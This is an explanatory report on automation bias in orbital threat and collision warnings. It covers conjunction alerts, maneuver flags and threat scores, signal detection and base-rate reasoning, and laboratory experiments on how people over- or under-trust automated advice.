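# Automation bias and human judgment in automated orbital threat warnings

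## What automated space warnings say and how people can misjudge them

Space domain awareness means tracking objects in orbit and working out what they are, what they are doing and why. Satellite operators need it to avoid collisions, and armed forces need it to protect the satellites they depend on. By April 2026 surveillance networks had cataloged more than 40,000 objects, according to *Collision avoidance*, an overview from the German Aerospace Center (DLR). That is too many orbits for people to compare by hand, so software compares them and passes on the cases that look worth human attention.

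Those cases arrive as one of three outputs. A conjunction alert warns that two objects will pass close to each other. A maneuver flag indicates that an object's tracked orbit no longer matches its predicted orbit, which suggests that the object fired a thruster. A threat score is a number or rank that software assigns to an object or event to show how dangerous it may be. People who receive these outputs can trust them too much or too little, and either mistake can lead to the loss of a satellite. Telling which mistake someone made is hard because some of these outputs are much harder to verify later than others.

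### From sensor to decision

A warning starts when a radar or telescope records where an object was at a few moments. Software matches these observations to an object in the catalog and fits an orbit to them. The fitted orbit gives an estimate of the object's position and velocity and a measure of how far off that estimate may be. The software then projects the orbit forward in time and compares the result with another satellite's predicted path or with the next set of observations.

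Errors can enter an alert before anyone sees it. NASA (2026) explains in its collision avoidance handbook that most sensors also have other uses, so they work from a prioritized list of objects. Bad weather, equipment outages or poor viewing angles can also prevent a requested observation. When an object has few recent observations, the estimate of its orbit is poor, and so is anything software computes from that estimate.

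In the US military, the 18th Space Defense Squadron maintains the catalog of space objects and the 19th searches it for close approaches. The search software moves an imaginary volume along a protected satellite's predicted path and picks out every object predicted to enter it. The 19th then posts a conjunction data message (CDM), which gives the time, miss distance and uncertainty of the close approach and usually a collision probability. The format comes from CCSDS's *Blue Books*, international standards for space data, so that organizations with different methods can send the same kind of message.

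The squadron's job ends there. The satellite's owner, or a company the owner hires, judges how serious the risk is. For NASA's robotic spacecraft, an analysis team at Goddard Space Flight Center checks the data, works out the risk and helps the mission's operators decide what to do.

The final steps are different for a warning about a foreign satellite's behavior. An analyst reviews it, perhaps on a fused data platform, which is software that merges data from many sensors and sources into one display or set of alerts. If the warning looks serious, the analyst reports it to a commander. The military calls this work battle management. *Space Force opens secretive space tracking to commercial firms* (Erwin, 2026) describes battle management systems as the ones that let operators see what is happening in orbit, assess possible threats and decide how to respond.

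### Conjunction alerts

The current version of *The Resident Space Objects Network* (2023) reproduces a public CDM of 25 April 2024. It lists a close approach between a piece of debris from a CZ-6A rocket and the satellite GEOS 3, with a miss distance of 286 meters and a collision probability of about 0.00035, or 1 in 2,860. According to NASA, operators have largely settled on 1 in 10,000 as the probability at which to act, so this event was above the threshold.

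Software estimates the probability that two objects will collide from their predicted separation, the uncertainty in both orbits and their combined size. The estimate does not account for why either object is there or how much debris a collision would make. It assumes that both objects will stay on their predicted paths, but an active satellite whose owner has not shared its plans may leave its path. The size can also be a guess, because TraCSS, the US civilian service that is taking over routine conjunction warnings from the military, assigns a radius of 5 meters to a payload and 1 meter to a piece of debris when the owner has supplied no measurements. The Office of Space Commerce's *TraCSS User Handbook* (2026) cautions that these defaults can overstate the risk. The 2024 message lists sizes of 1 for the debris and 5 for the satellite, which look like the same kind of default.

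Some dangers produce no alert. The public catalog covers objects larger than about 10 centimeters. Operators also receive no CDMs for new fragments just after a satellite breaks up, a period DLR calls a "blackout", because nobody has yet worked out the fragments' orbits.

A satellite operator usually has days to respond to a collision warning. TraCSS screens about every four hours, and its routine catalog search looks five days ahead in low orbit and ten days ahead in higher orbits. Waiting is often sensible, since NASA's handbook notes that most collision risks drop to a low level as more tracking data comes in. But moving later requires a larger maneuver, and the handbook gives no firm rule for deciding whether to wait or move early, so the choice may depend on who is on shift.

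While the operator waits, the military screeners can raise the object's priority or assign another sensor to it. The operator can also call the other satellite's owner, if there is one, because two satellites that dodge independently may collide. An operator who decides to move can first submit the planned path to TraCSS, which generally checks it for new close approaches within minutes. The operator can also do nothing if the data are too poor to act on. For example, if the last good tracking of the debris is too old, a maneuver may make the situation worse.

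The warning concerns a physical quantity that later tracking can check. New observations refine the estimate before the pass, and afterwards they show roughly how far apart the two objects were. A single safe pass proves little, because the objects would miss each other 2,859 times out of 2,860 even if the figure of 1 in 2,860 was exactly right. But someone who compares predicted positions with actual ones over thousands of passes can learn whether the stated uncertainties were realistic.

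### Maneuver flags

Software detects possible maneuvers by predicting where an object should be if it has fired no thruster, then comparing that prediction with new observations. If the gap is larger than ordinary error would explain, the software reports a possible burn. The gap is evidence of a maneuver but not proof, because a surge in atmospheric drag or an observation matched to the wrong object can also cause one. *Space Maneuver Evaluation Benchmark (SMEB) Concept of Operations, and Operational Concept* (Hamilton, Ratcliff and colleagues, 2026), a student project for a Space Force laboratory, treats such gaps as candidates for review and says they are not "authoritative maneuver truth". It adds that the field has no widely adopted way to grade maneuver detectors under the same conditions. An analyst may therefore have to interpret a flag without knowing how often that detector is wrong.

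A flag also doesn't show why a satellite maneuvered. A satellite may fire its thrusters to hold its position, avoid debris, or approach another satellite, and the first observations may look much alike. Most maneuvers are unannounced, according to an opinion article in SpaceNews. Software can detect the signature of a maneuver in noisy data, according to the same article, but people still have to identify and vet it.

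Those people are mostly surveillance analysts. The 18th Space Defense Squadron, for instance, does this work with a system called ATLAS, which Ayre, in *ATLAS*, describes as a primary tool for its operators. Abbot and Wallace of MIT's Lincoln Laboratory point out that surveillance analysts do not control the satellites they watch and must infer any change from sensor data. The satellite's owner knows whether it maneuvered, so the analyst can find out whether a flag was correct if the owner will say, or if enough tracking follows. If the analyst misses a real maneuver, the satellite may drift off its predicted path and become lost, and finding it again takes sensor time away from the rest of the catalog.

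The analyst's time to respond depends partly on how the detector is set. Squires, Griffith and colleagues at LeoLabs, a company that tracks satellites by radar, describe a detector that can flag a suspected burn from the first measurements after it, or wait for more measurements and produce fewer false positives. LeoLabs told SpaceNews that it once needed three orbits after a burn to confirm the maneuver and can now often find the satellite's new position after one, which takes roughly an hour and a half at low altitude. Geostationary satellites are harder to track because few sensors can detect objects that far away.

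The easiest response is to wait for the next pass. An analyst in a hurry can ask for an observation from another sensor, and a standing arrangement exists for this. According to Space Systems Command, the Joint Commercial Operations cell sends commercial sensor providers a ranked list of objects to revisit often, and a satellite can be listed because of its behavior. The analyst can also contact the satellite's owner, have the new orbit screened for close approaches, or report the event to superiors.

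### Threat scores

A threat score assigns a meaning to events like these. One patent, *Intelligent threat assessment module, method and system for space situational awareness system*, describes the components in terms familiar from criminal cases: capability, hostile motive, opportunity and suspicious behavior. Sensors can supply some of the evidence for opportunity and behavior, but they cannot measure motive. Estimates of capability often come from intelligence or from guesses about the hardware.

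The student prototype described in *Hostile Intent Probability Engine* (Christopherson, Kardas and colleagues, 2026) estimates how likely it is that one satellite could collide with another, jam it, grapple it or direct energy at it. It combines these estimates into a "hostility score" using weights that operators can adjust. The score depends mostly on distance and assumed equipment, so a satellite that carries a jammer and passes within range will score high whether or not anybody intends to use the jammer. The prototype also counts signs that bear more directly on intent, such as repeated approaches, though an inspection mission or a shared orbit could also produce these. The students tested it on generated data, in which whoever wrote the scenario decided which satellite was hostile.

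Commercial products contain similar judgments. LeoLabs' *Detect, monitor, and assess orbital threats* says the company bases its threat warnings on past close approaches and its own curated catalog of "adversary spacecraft". So somebody has decided that the owner is an adversary before the satellite does anything. The same maneuver would get a different score with a different list or different weights.

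These scores are meant for military analysts and commanders, who have no standard deadline for acting on them. They may have days before a predicted approach, but no time if a satellite is already within jamming range. They can keep watching, request more sensors or intelligence, report to their superiors, move the satellite that seems to be in danger, or prepare to respond. Colonel Agrawal of the US Space Force says in *The military's squad of satellite trackers is now routinely going on alert* that forces sometimes go on alert over a new launch, and that commanders plan how to detect, track and target the objects it puts in orbit in case they are "hostile".

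Analysts may never be able to test the part of the score that concerns intent. Suppose a foreign satellite approaches, the score rises, the commander moves the threatened satellite away, and nothing else happens. The commander may have prevented an attack, or the foreign satellite may only have been taking photographs. The government that sent it has little reason to explain, and more radar tracking will not reveal its purpose. Analysts can still check whether the approach took place and whether the satellite carried the equipment that the software assumed, but the score can be wrong about intent even if both are confirmed.

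### The errors people make

*AI Safety and Automation Bias* (Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita, 2024) defines automation bias as a tendency to rely too heavily on an automated system, in severe cases even against contrary evidence. Relying too heavily means giving the system's output more weight than its accuracy warrants. An analyst shows this bias if she calls a satellite dangerous because its threat score is high, although she knows the score is based on a single bad track.

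Automation bias leads to two kinds of mistake. A commission error is acting on an automated output that is wrong. For example, an operator uses fuel to avoid debris when the alert actually came from an observation of some other object. Moving a satellite because of a correctly calculated collision risk of 1 in 2,860 is not a commission error, even if the debris would have missed. An omission error is missing a problem because the automation did not report it. After a breakup, for example, an operator may assume that the satellite is safe because no CDM has come, when the fragments are not in the catalog yet.

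The review *Complacency and bias in human use of automation* (2010) treats complacency as a closely related problem of attention, in which a person with other work to do stops checking the automation. Researchers distinguish compliance, which is acting when an alert sounds, from reliance, which is assuming that all is well when no alert sounds. For example, a watch officer shows reliance when, on a busy launch day, he fails to notice that a radar has dropped out and that the maneuver detector has stopped issuing alerts because it has no data.

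People also trust automation too little. Algorithm aversion means rejecting automated advice that is better than one's own judgment. A flight engineer who saw one alarming CDM come to nothing may go back to her own rough estimates of miss distances, even though the CDMs have been more accurate. Alarm fatigue is a slower or weaker response to alerts after many that needed no action. For example, a night-shift analyst who has closed forty harmless maneuver flags may open the forty-first two hours late. This can look like algorithm aversion, but it can happen even to analysts who trust the system.

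The alternative to all of these is calibrated trust, which rises and falls with how reliable the automation is in each case. An operator with calibrated trust would accept a collision estimate for a dead rocket body that several radars tracked this morning, but would ask for more tracking if the last observation was five days old. Trust in threat scores is harder to calibrate because they have no record of accuracy. Where the intent stays unknown, nobody can say for certain whether a commander who followed the score made a commission error.

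### Approving an action and supervising one

Some automated systems act only after a person approves, which engineers call having a human in the loop. Others act by themselves while a person watches and can step in, which they call having a human on the loop. Collision avoidance uses both. Many organizations keep analysts on call around the clock to make the final decision on a maneuver, while SpaceX lets software decide using probability thresholds, as DLR reports. NASA wants any automated system to let ground controllers pause or abort a planned maneuver.

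The two roles differ in what happens when the person does nothing. If an analyst who must approve a maneuver doesn't respond, the satellite stays on its path, toward the debris if the alert was right. Under a supervisor, the satellite moves unless the supervisor intervenes, so a bad maneuver goes ahead if the alert was wrong and the supervisor misses it. The analyst has to decide each case, though approval can become a habit, while a supervisor may go weeks without intervening. Stilwell, Quakenbush and colleagues, in *Human Factors for Space Operators*, expect complacency to become a new risk as space operators move from active control to monitoring, which takes them further from the data.

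The two roles can also exist in one chain. An industry author in The Space Review describes software that updates orbits and detects maneuvers without a human in the loop. A commander who must approve the response at the end of such a chain still controls the action but has no part in deciding whether a maneuver took place.

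## Theory: how much an alert should change an operator's mind

Judging whether an operator trusted an alert too much or too little requires knowing how much the alert should have changed her mind. Signal detection theory, which covers any yes-or-no judgment based on ambiguous evidence, gives a way to work this out. Engineers developed it in the 1950s for electronic signals, and psychologists later applied it to people.

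### Four outcomes and a threshold

A maneuver detector measures the gap between a satellite's predicted and observed positions. The gap tends to be large for satellites that have fired a thruster and small for the others, but the two groups overlap because a gentle burn can leave a small gap and a surge in drag can leave a large one. The designer has to choose a threshold, the gap size above which the software flags a maneuver. Each case then has one of four outcomes. If the satellite did maneuver, a flag is a hit and no flag is a miss. If it did not, a flag is a false alarm and no flag is a correct rejection.

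A lower threshold produces more hits and more false alarms. *Psychological Science Can Improve Diagnostic Decisions* (Swets, Dawes and Monahan, 2000) illustrates this with mammograms. A radiologist who orders more tests whenever the probability of cancer passes 5% might find 80 of every 100 cancers and alarm 20 of every 100 healthy women. If she drops the threshold to 2%, she might find 95 of the cancers but alarm 50 of the healthy women, without reading the images any better. Only better evidence, such as more radar measurements after a suspected burn, can reduce misses and false alarms at the same time.

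A hit rate means little by itself, since a detector that flagged every satellite on every pass would have a hit rate of 100%. According to Swets and colleagues, buyers of cockpit warning systems commonly demanded a high hit rate without mentioning false alarms, and manufacturers complied. To compare two detectors fairly, an engineer plots each one's hit rate against its false alarm rate at many thresholds. The area under each curve measures the detector's accuracy separately from the choice of threshold. It equals the share of trials in which the detector, given one real threat and one harmless case, would pick out the real one, so a coin toss scores 50% and a perfect detector scores 100%.

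The best threshold depends on how much loss each error causes and how common the real cases are. Suppose responding to a harmless event causes a loss F, missing a hostile one causes a loss M, and the probability of hostility given the evidence is p. If the response works, the expected loss is (1 − p) × F from responding and p × M from doing nothing, so the operator should respond whenever p is greater than F / (F + M). When a miss causes 99 times as much loss as a needless response, the operator should respond whenever p is above 1%.

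Satellite operators already behave roughly like this. They usually maneuver when the chance of a collision exceeds 1 in 10,000, which makes sense if a collision costs about 10,000 times as much as a maneuver.

The person who receives the alert also has a threshold, and may never have thought about where it is. In the 1970s the US Air Force carried 149 metal specimens to 17 bases, where 121 technicians inspected them for cracks with ultrasound and 133 with eddy currents. According to Swets and colleagues, some technicians reported cracks in almost none of the uncracked specimens and others reported them in almost all. Two watch officers with the same display could differ as widely about what counts as a threat.

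### A base-rate example with invented numbers

The frequency of hostile events matters more than most people expect. The numbers in this example are invented because threat scores have no record of accuracy to draw on. Suppose that 1 in 10,000 events in orbit is hostile, and that software flags 99% of hostile events and wrongly flags 1% of harmless ones.

Out of a million events, 100 are hostile, and the software flags 99 of them. It also flags 9,999 of the 999,900 harmless events. The analyst therefore receives 10,098 flags, of which 99, or about 1%, are correct.

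The figure of 99% is the probability of a flag if the event is hostile. The analyst needs the reverse, the probability that the event is hostile if there is a flag, and Bayes' theorem converts one into the other:

odds after the flag = odds before the flag × (hit rate ÷ false alarm rate)

Here the flag multiplies the odds by 99 ÷ 1, or 99. The odds were 1 to 9,999 before the flag, so afterwards they are 1 to 101. The flag is strong evidence, but the odds are still low because they started very low.

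The same arithmetic applies to real screening programs. Swets and colleagues cite a company that screens its employees for HIV, where about 3 in 1,000 carry the virus. Even when an employee tests positive on both a screening test and a confirmatory test, the probability of infection is only 13%. They also cite an estimate for a detector of plastic explosives in luggage, which had a hit rate of 95% and a false alarm rate of 5%. Because bombs are so rare, the detector would have raised 5 million false alarms for each true one.

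In a crisis the starting odds change. If a foreign government has threatened to attack satellites, an analyst may reasonably think that 1 in 100 of the events she sees is hostile, or even 1 in 10. The software has not changed, but its flags now mean something else:

| Hostile events overall | Flagged events that are hostile | Unflagged events that are hostile |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10,000 | about 1% | 1 in 990,000 |
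| 1 in 1,000 | about 9% | 1 in 99,000 |
| 1 in 100 | 50% | 1 in 9,800 |
| 1 in 10 | about 92% | 1 in 890 |

When 1 in 100 events is hostile, an analyst who still dismisses flags as she did in peacetime will be wrong half the time. An unflagged event is then about as likely to be hostile as an average event was before the crisis (last column), so an operator has less reason to relax when the software reports nothing.

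The table holds the detector's error rates fixed, but they might change in a crisis. Nervous owners may move their satellites more often, which would produce more harmless maneuvers that look suspicious, and an attacker may try to make a burn look routine. The starting odds are also a judgment. An analyst who raises them because of a report the software has already used in its score counts that report twice, which is a particular risk on fused data platforms whose feeds share a source. A second flag helps only if it is independent of the first. In the peacetime example, an independent second flag with the same accuracy would raise the probability of hostility to about 50%, while one computed from the same bad radar track would add nothing.

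### When distrust is good reasoning

In this example, 99% of peacetime flags are false, so an analyst is justified in believing that most of them are. A supervisor who saw her close one flag after another might mistake her accurate judgment for algorithm aversion or alarm fatigue.

The cost rule still determines how she should respond to the flags. A probability of 1% might be too low to justify moving a satellite or waking a general, yet high enough to justify an extra observation from another sensor, which requires few resources. Swets and colleagues point out that a decision maker can set several thresholds, each for a stronger action. An analyst who orders a second look at every flag and reports only those that survive it is using the software well, even though she expects nearly every flag to be false.

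An analyst would be wrong to treat flagged and unflagged events alike. In the peacetime example, a flagged event is more than 9,000 times as likely to be hostile as an unflagged one, and an analyst who closes flags without looking at them ignores that difference. The number of flags she dismisses is therefore a poor measure of whether she trusts the software too little. A better measure is whether she examines flagged events more closely than unflagged ones, and more closely still when the starting odds rise.

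Hit rates and false alarm rates are also hard to check for threat scores. They come from cases in which somebody later learned the truth, and Swets and colleagues warn that the system being tested should play no part in deciding what the truth was. If analysts record an approach as hostile partly because its threat score was high, the software will look more accurate than it is.

### Compliance and reliance

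In *Conceptual issues in the study of dynamic hazard warnings*, Meyer distinguished compliance with alerts from reliance on their absence. Compliance should depend on the positive predictive value, which is the share of alerts that are right, and reliance on the negative predictive value, which is the share of silences that are right. In the peacetime example, the positive predictive value is about 1% and the negative predictive value is 99.9999%, so an ideal analyst would rarely take strong action on an alert and would hardly ever worry without one.

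False alarms mainly lower the share of flags that are right, and misses mainly lower the chance that an unflagged event is not hostile. If the false alarm rate in the example doubles to 2%, the share of flags that are right falls by half, to about 0.5%, while the risk that an unflagged event is hostile barely changes. If the software instead misses 2% of hostile events rather than 1%, that risk doubles, and the share of flags that are right hardly changes. A rational operator who gets many false alarms should become slower to act on alerts (the "cry-wolf effect") but no more watchful between them. An operator whose software often misses hostile events should watch the raw data more closely but still respond quickly to alerts.

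People only partly follow this pattern. Dixon, Wickens and McCarley (2006), in *On The Independence of Compliance and Reliance*, had 32 students keep a drifting target centered with a joystick while watching a hard-to-read gauge. The gauge failed, meaning it left its safe range, in half of the trials. One group had no alarm, one had an alarm that was always right, one had an alarm that caught every failure but often gave false alarms, and one had an alarm that gave no false alarms but missed 32 of 40 failures. The researchers told the students which kind of error to expect.

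As expected, students whose alarm missed failures responded to it as quickly as those with the perfect alarm, in about 0.4 seconds, but steered worse because they kept checking the gauge. False alarms had a wider effect, slowing the response to real alarms to 1.7 seconds and also worsening students' steering while the alarm was silent, although they could have ignored the gauge completely at those times. These students seem to have concluded that the alarm was generally poor. *On The Independence of Compliance and Reliance* also cites eye-tracking results from *Pilot Dependence on Imperfect Diagnostic Automation in Simulated UAV Flights*, by Wickens, Dixon and colleagues, in which frequent false alarms drew pilots' eyes toward the raw data and away from their other work.

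The extreme alarms each made only one kind of error, which might explain the result. Wiczorek, Meyer and Guenzler's *On the Relation Between Reliance and Compliance* tested cues that could make both kinds. Sixty students searched blurred images for the digit 3, with a red cue for "threat" and a green cue for "no threat". Making the green cue less accurate did not change how students responded to the red one. But when only 75% of the red cues were right, students stopped relying on the green cue, even though 90% of the green cues were right.

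Nobody has settled why false alarms have this wider effect. Wiczorek and colleagues found it even when they told students about every error after each trial, which suggests that it doesn't arise only because false alarms are easier to notice than misses. They suggest that people may fear a miss more than a false alarm, and so check for themselves whenever they doubt the system. They also cite an experiment by Gérard and Manzey in which a few misses were enough to cut reliance sharply, while compliance fell only after a larger increase in false alarms. That result fits the fear of misses, and it also means operators may tolerate many false alarms before they stop responding.

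The students in the blurred-image task also gave the cues too little weight. They would have done better by obeying the cue every time, even in the groups where both kinds of cue were right at least 90% of the time. Their undertrust was an error, unlike the sound skepticism of the peacetime analyst. These students saw a target in half of the images, while a threat analyst might never see one. *On the Relation Between Reliance and Compliance* shows how the two kinds of trust affect each other, but it can't show how far analysts would trust warnings about events this rare.

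The rarity of attacks also makes it hard to judge how much to rely on a detector. If 1 in 10,000 events is hostile, a detector that is switched off will still be correct to give no alert 99.99% of the time. So an operator who has seen years without an attack has learned almost nothing about whether the software would detect one.

### Attention and the paradox of reliable automation

So far we have assumed that the operator weighs each alert before deciding. A complacent operator, who is busy with other work and has stopped checking, may not weigh it at all. *Complacency and bias in human use of automation*, a review by Parasuraman and Manzey, proposes a single model for complacency and automation bias, which researchers had mostly studied separately. Parasuraman and Manzey argue that automation bias, which had looked like an ordinary mental shortcut in decision making, results from where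 people direct their attention, much as complacency does.

In the model, causes in the person, the situation and the automation act on each other over time. Suppose an analyst is on a busy shift and her maneuver detector has been right for months. Every time she checked the raw tracking data, it agreed with the software, and the check took ten minutes from her other work. Nothing bad happened when she skipped it. She therefore checks less, which gives her fewer chances to find an error that would make her start again. When the detector eventually fails, she may miss a maneuver it did not flag (an omission error) or pass on a false flag that the tracking data would have contradicted (a commission error).

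Skitka's experiment in *Automation* supports the view that attention matters as well as belief. Students with an automated aid thought it less reliable than it was, yet they missed far more of the events it failed to announce than students without an aid did. If they had acted on that belief, they would have watched the gauges more closely.

This leads to the paradox of reliable automation: the more consistently accurate a system is, the harder its rare failures are to catch. Skitka's aid announced 94% of events, and students missed many of the few it didn't announce. The worst alarm in Dixon and colleagues' experiment missed 80% of failures, and students who knew this caught about 95% of the failures it missed. The tasks differed, so this comparison is only suggestive, but it fits the paradox. This doesn't make a worse detector a better choice, since Skitka's students did better overall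 with the aid than without it because it helped with many ordinary events.

The lapse is not entirely foolish, because in the peacetime example an analyst would have to examine about 990,000 unflagged events to find the one hostile event the software missed. If engineers raised the hit rate to 99.9%, she would have to examine nearly ten million. Nobody can stay alert through that many. According to *Complacency and bias in human use of automation*, both experts and beginners become complacent, and simple practice does not fix this.

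### Predictions for conjunction alerts and threat warnings

Conjunction alerts are frequent and later tracking can check them, so operators should be able to learn how far to trust the software. The theory predicts that they will dismiss most alerts but respond faster and more often as the collision probability rises. Slow responses even to high-probability alerts after a run of harmless ones would be evidence of alarm fatigue. Maneuvering as readily for low-probability alerts as for high-probability ones would suggest too much compliance. The crack inspections would also suggest that different organizations act at quite different thresholds unless they follow a shared rule.

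The theory is less clear about what satellite operators will do when no conjunction alert arrives. An operator who receives alerts all day may come to assume that every danger produces one. But in experiments, people who received many false alarms kept checking the raw data, which suggests the opposite. The outcome may depend on workload, since the attentional model predicts omission errors mainly among operators with many satellites and other duties.

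Threat warnings are a harder case, because real attacks are rare and intent often never becomes known. In quiet periods analysts should doubt most warnings, and they will usually be right to. But they may also doubt the first real one, or lose time confirming it. In a crisis the same warning should get a much quicker response, so wrong responses to false warnings should cluster in periods of tension, and failures to act on true ones in periods of calm. Researchers can test this against past warning failures, although investigators tend to study the cases that ended badly.

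Without feedback, analysts cannot learn from experience how accurate a threat score is. Their trust should depend on other things, such as the software's reputation, the look of the display or what a commander expects. An experiment could test this by giving analysts scores of different accuracy without telling them which were right. If analysts still trusted the more accurate scores more, the prediction would be wrong, and they would have to be judging the scores against other evidence.

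## Controlled experiments on following automated advice

An experimenter can plant a wrong alert, leave the evidence against it on the screen and count how many people follow it anyway. Such a count is nearly impossible in an operations center, where nobody knows in advance which alerts will be wrong, and errors in threat scores may never be discovered. Psychologists have run such experiments since the 1990s, first with simulated aircraft and later with a simulated life-support system and a military identification task. Most used students, the largest used members of the general public, and none tested satellite operators, so the results apply to space operations only as far as the tasks are similar.

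### Simulated flights with a fallible aid

Linda Skitka, Kathleen Mosier and their colleagues did much of the early work, in collaboration with NASA's Ames Research Center. In Skitka's experiment, mentioned earlier, 80 students flew eight short flights on a desktop simulator. Each student used a joystick to stay lined up with a moving target while watching a set of gauges and a map. When a gauge entered its red zone or the aircraft passed a marked point, the student had to press the right button. Half the students also had a computer aid that announced these events and told them what to press.

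The aid failed 12 times over 100 events. It did not announce six events, and six other times it gave an instruction that the gauges or the map contradicted. The researchers had told students that the aid could fail in both ways and that the gauges and map were always right, so students could catch every error by looking at another part of the same screen.

Students with the aid missed an average of 2.44 of the six unannounced events (41%), compared with 0.18 (3%) for students without it. (Skitka's discussion gives the aided students' accuracy on these events as 65%, but the average implies 59%.) Commission errors, in which students obeyed a wrong instruction, were even more common, averaging 3.92 out of six. Nearly half of the students obeyed five or six of the wrong instructions, and only one obeyed none. Commission errors have no baseline because students without the aid received no instructions,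 but ordinary slips seem unlikely to explain an error rate of about two-thirds.

The aid's overall benefit was modest. Students with the aid responded correctly to an average of 89 of the 100 events, compared with 84 for those without it. This improvement may not justify using the aid if the few events it fails to announce are the dangerous ones.

Satellite operators can't work without software, but they can keep using other evidence, such as another owner's maneuver plan or news that a satellite has broken up. Skitka's results suggest that a working alert system makes people less likely to look at such evidence, even when they know the system misses things.

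Some students seem to have knowingly left the job to the aid. Those who agreed that it let them "off-load responsibility" for the gauges and map made more errors of both kinds, while those who thought the aid often failed made fewer. The second result suggests that beliefs about reliability matter, but the causation could also run the other way, because students who caught more of the aid's errors would give it a lower rating.

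### Trained pilots and second crew members

Students in a simulator have no professional habits to guard against errors and nothing at stake. In *Automation Bias*, Mosier, Skitka and colleagues therefore tested pilots of "glass-cockpit" aircraft, in which computer screens have replaced most of the dials. The pilots flew simulated flights in which they could make both omission and commission errors.

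Aviation Today's *Safety in Avionics* (2000), a trade-press account of research on automation bias, reports that virtually all the pilots studied shut down an engine because of a false fire message, although they had been reminded of five other signs of an engine fire. Shutting down an engine is a serious step, and the pilots knew of other signs to check, though a quick response can be sensible when a real fire would be far worse than a lost engine. Their experience did not prevent the error, and it might even have contributed if years of accurate fire warnings had taught them to act at once.

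A watch floor usually has more than one person on duty. Skitka tested whether a second person catches what the first one misses by comparing 48 pairs of students with 48 students working alone. In each pair, one student flew the simulator while the other helped watch for events and also did multiplication problems. On average, students missed 1.85 of six unannounced events and obeyed 3.25 of six wrong instructions, with no reliable difference between those who had a partner and those who didn't. A parallel experiment at NASA Ames also found automation bias in two-pilot crews, though it had no single pilots for comparison.

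Like many second analysts, the second student had other work to do and saw the same screen as the first. A colleague who looks at an independent source might do better, but this experiment did not test that. Skitka also tried prompts and extra training, but only teaching students about the errors themselves reduced the number of wrong instructions they followed.

### Failing to check, and checking without seeing

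A person who follows wrong automated advice may never have looked at the evidence against it, or may have looked and decided that the computer was more likely to be right. An order to check the raw data would help only in the first case.

Skitka gave 70 students a written problem that included all of the evidence. They had to imagine that they were flying a twin-engine plane and had heard a bang and smelled smoke. The computer reported that the first engine was on fire, but the gauges indicated that the second one was failing. The students chose which engine to shut down in 18 versions of the problem, which varied the stated reliability of the computer, the stated reliability of the gauges and the distance to the nearest airport.

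On average they favored neither source. They usually followed whichever was more reliable, and split about evenly when the two were equally reliable. In a similar problem about an overheating car, 69 other students also showed no overall preference for the computer. Skitka concluded that commission errors happen mainly because people don't check other sources, not because they check and then discount what they find.

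Many individual students leaned toward either the computer or the gauges on the engine problem, which she took as a sign that some people prefer automated information and others prefer gauges. The preference was probably mild. On her scale from −1 (always follow the gauges) to 1 (always follow the computer), scores clustered around −0.33 and 0.33. The two sources were equally reliable in six of the 18 versions, so a student who followed the more reliable source whenever there was one and broke every tie the same way would score either −0.33 or 0.33.

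The written problems also left out the conditions under which automation bias appears, since the students were not busy and knew how reliable each source was. An analyst with a threat score doesn't know how often the score is right, or how often she reads the tracking data correctly herself.

Manzey, Reichenbach and Onnasch (2012), in *Human Performance Consequences of Automated Decision Aids*, studied checking more directly, using a simulator that logged every reading a participant opened. They trained 56 engineering students to run the life-support system of a space capsule. When an alarm sounded, the student had to identify the failed part, such as a leaking valve or faulty sensor, and order the right repair. The readings stayed hidden until the student clicked on them, then appeared for ten seconds. Meanwhile, the student had to record the carbon dioxide level every minute and respond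 to an icon that appeared at random.

Fourteen students diagnosed the faults without help. The other 42 had an aid that proposed a diagnosis, with an explicit warning to check it before ordering a repair. The aid was right about 18 faults in a row and then wrong about the next one. Eighteen of the 42 students (43%) accepted the wrong diagnosis, while 13 of the 14 students without the aid diagnosed the same fault correctly. This comparison provides the baseline that was missing for Skitka's commission errors, and it shows that the fault was not simply too hard.

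Unexpectedly, the logs showed that only seven of the 18 students had skipped a reading they needed. The other 11 had opened every reading necessary to see that the aid was wrong, but followed it anyway. Students who caught the error spent longer on each reading than they had on earlier faults, as people do when something looks odd. Those who followed the wrong diagnosis spent no more time than usual.

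In a second experiment, with 88 other students, Manzey and colleagues stopped the simulation just after each student had accepted or rejected the wrong diagnosis and asked what the readings had been. Eleven students had accepted it, and six had not opened all of the readings. The other five had opened everything, but four of them could not correctly report what they had seen. Three said that the nitrogen flow was normal, as the wrong diagnosis implied, when it had been much lower. Only one student knew that the readings contradicted the diagnosis and accepted it anyway, and he could not clearly explain why. Of the 77 students who rejected the diagnosis, all but four could report the readings they had checked.

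Manzey and colleagues call this "looking-but-not-seeing" and attribute it to a failure of attention, in line with the attentional model of automation bias. Because the questions came after the decision, a student might instead have registered the low reading, chosen to follow the aid, and then misremembered the reading to fit that choice. But someone who noticed a contradiction would probably have paused over it, and in the first experiment the students who followed the aid did not pause. It seems that few students deliberately overruled the evidence.

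Across the two experiments, 16 of the 29 students who followed the wrong diagnosis had opened all of the evidence against it. A supervisor reviewing those 16 students' logs would have found nothing to criticize. A squadron could likewise require analysts to open the tracking data before passing on a maneuver flag, confirm that they all did, and still pass on flags that the data contradicted.

### Harder checks and more specific advice

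Students checked less thoroughly when checking took more work. While the aid was still giving correct diagnoses, they completed 97.6% of the necessary steps for the simplest faults but 91.1% for the most complex ones, which they could confirm only by adjusting the system and watching what happened. These checks took seconds, whereas confirming a maneuver flag may require another sensor or a wait until the satellite's next pass, so operators are presumably more tempted to skip it.

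The experiment also compared three versions of the aid. One gave only a diagnosis, a second added a list of actions, and the third carried out the whole repair once the student approved it. Students using the third version accepted diagnoses faster, in about 21 seconds instead of 28, and skipped more steps when a check was complex. But they did not follow the wrong diagnosis more often; five of the 14 students in that group did, compared with six and seven in the other groups. With groups this small, a real difference could easily go undetected.

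Two earlier experiments, which Manzey and colleagues review, found that correct advice from an automated aid improved performance, but that people did worse with wrong advice than with no aid. Sarter and Schroeder (2001) gave pilots an aid for dealing with ice on the aircraft. Rovira, McGarry and Parasuraman (2007) tested aids for command and control decisions, a task closer to that of a military watch floor. Wrong advice did more harm when the aid recommended what to do than when it only described the situation. This suggests that a wrong threat score would do more damage if the display paired it with a recommended response, though a recommendation would also save more time when the score was right.

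### How one failure changes behavior

In Manzey's second experiment, half of the students saw the aid give a wrong diagnosis at the start of the session. When the aid was wrong at the end, two of the 44 students who had seen the early error followed it, compared with nine of the 44 who had not. All the students had heard that the aid was imperfect, but seeing it fail had a stronger effect than the warning.

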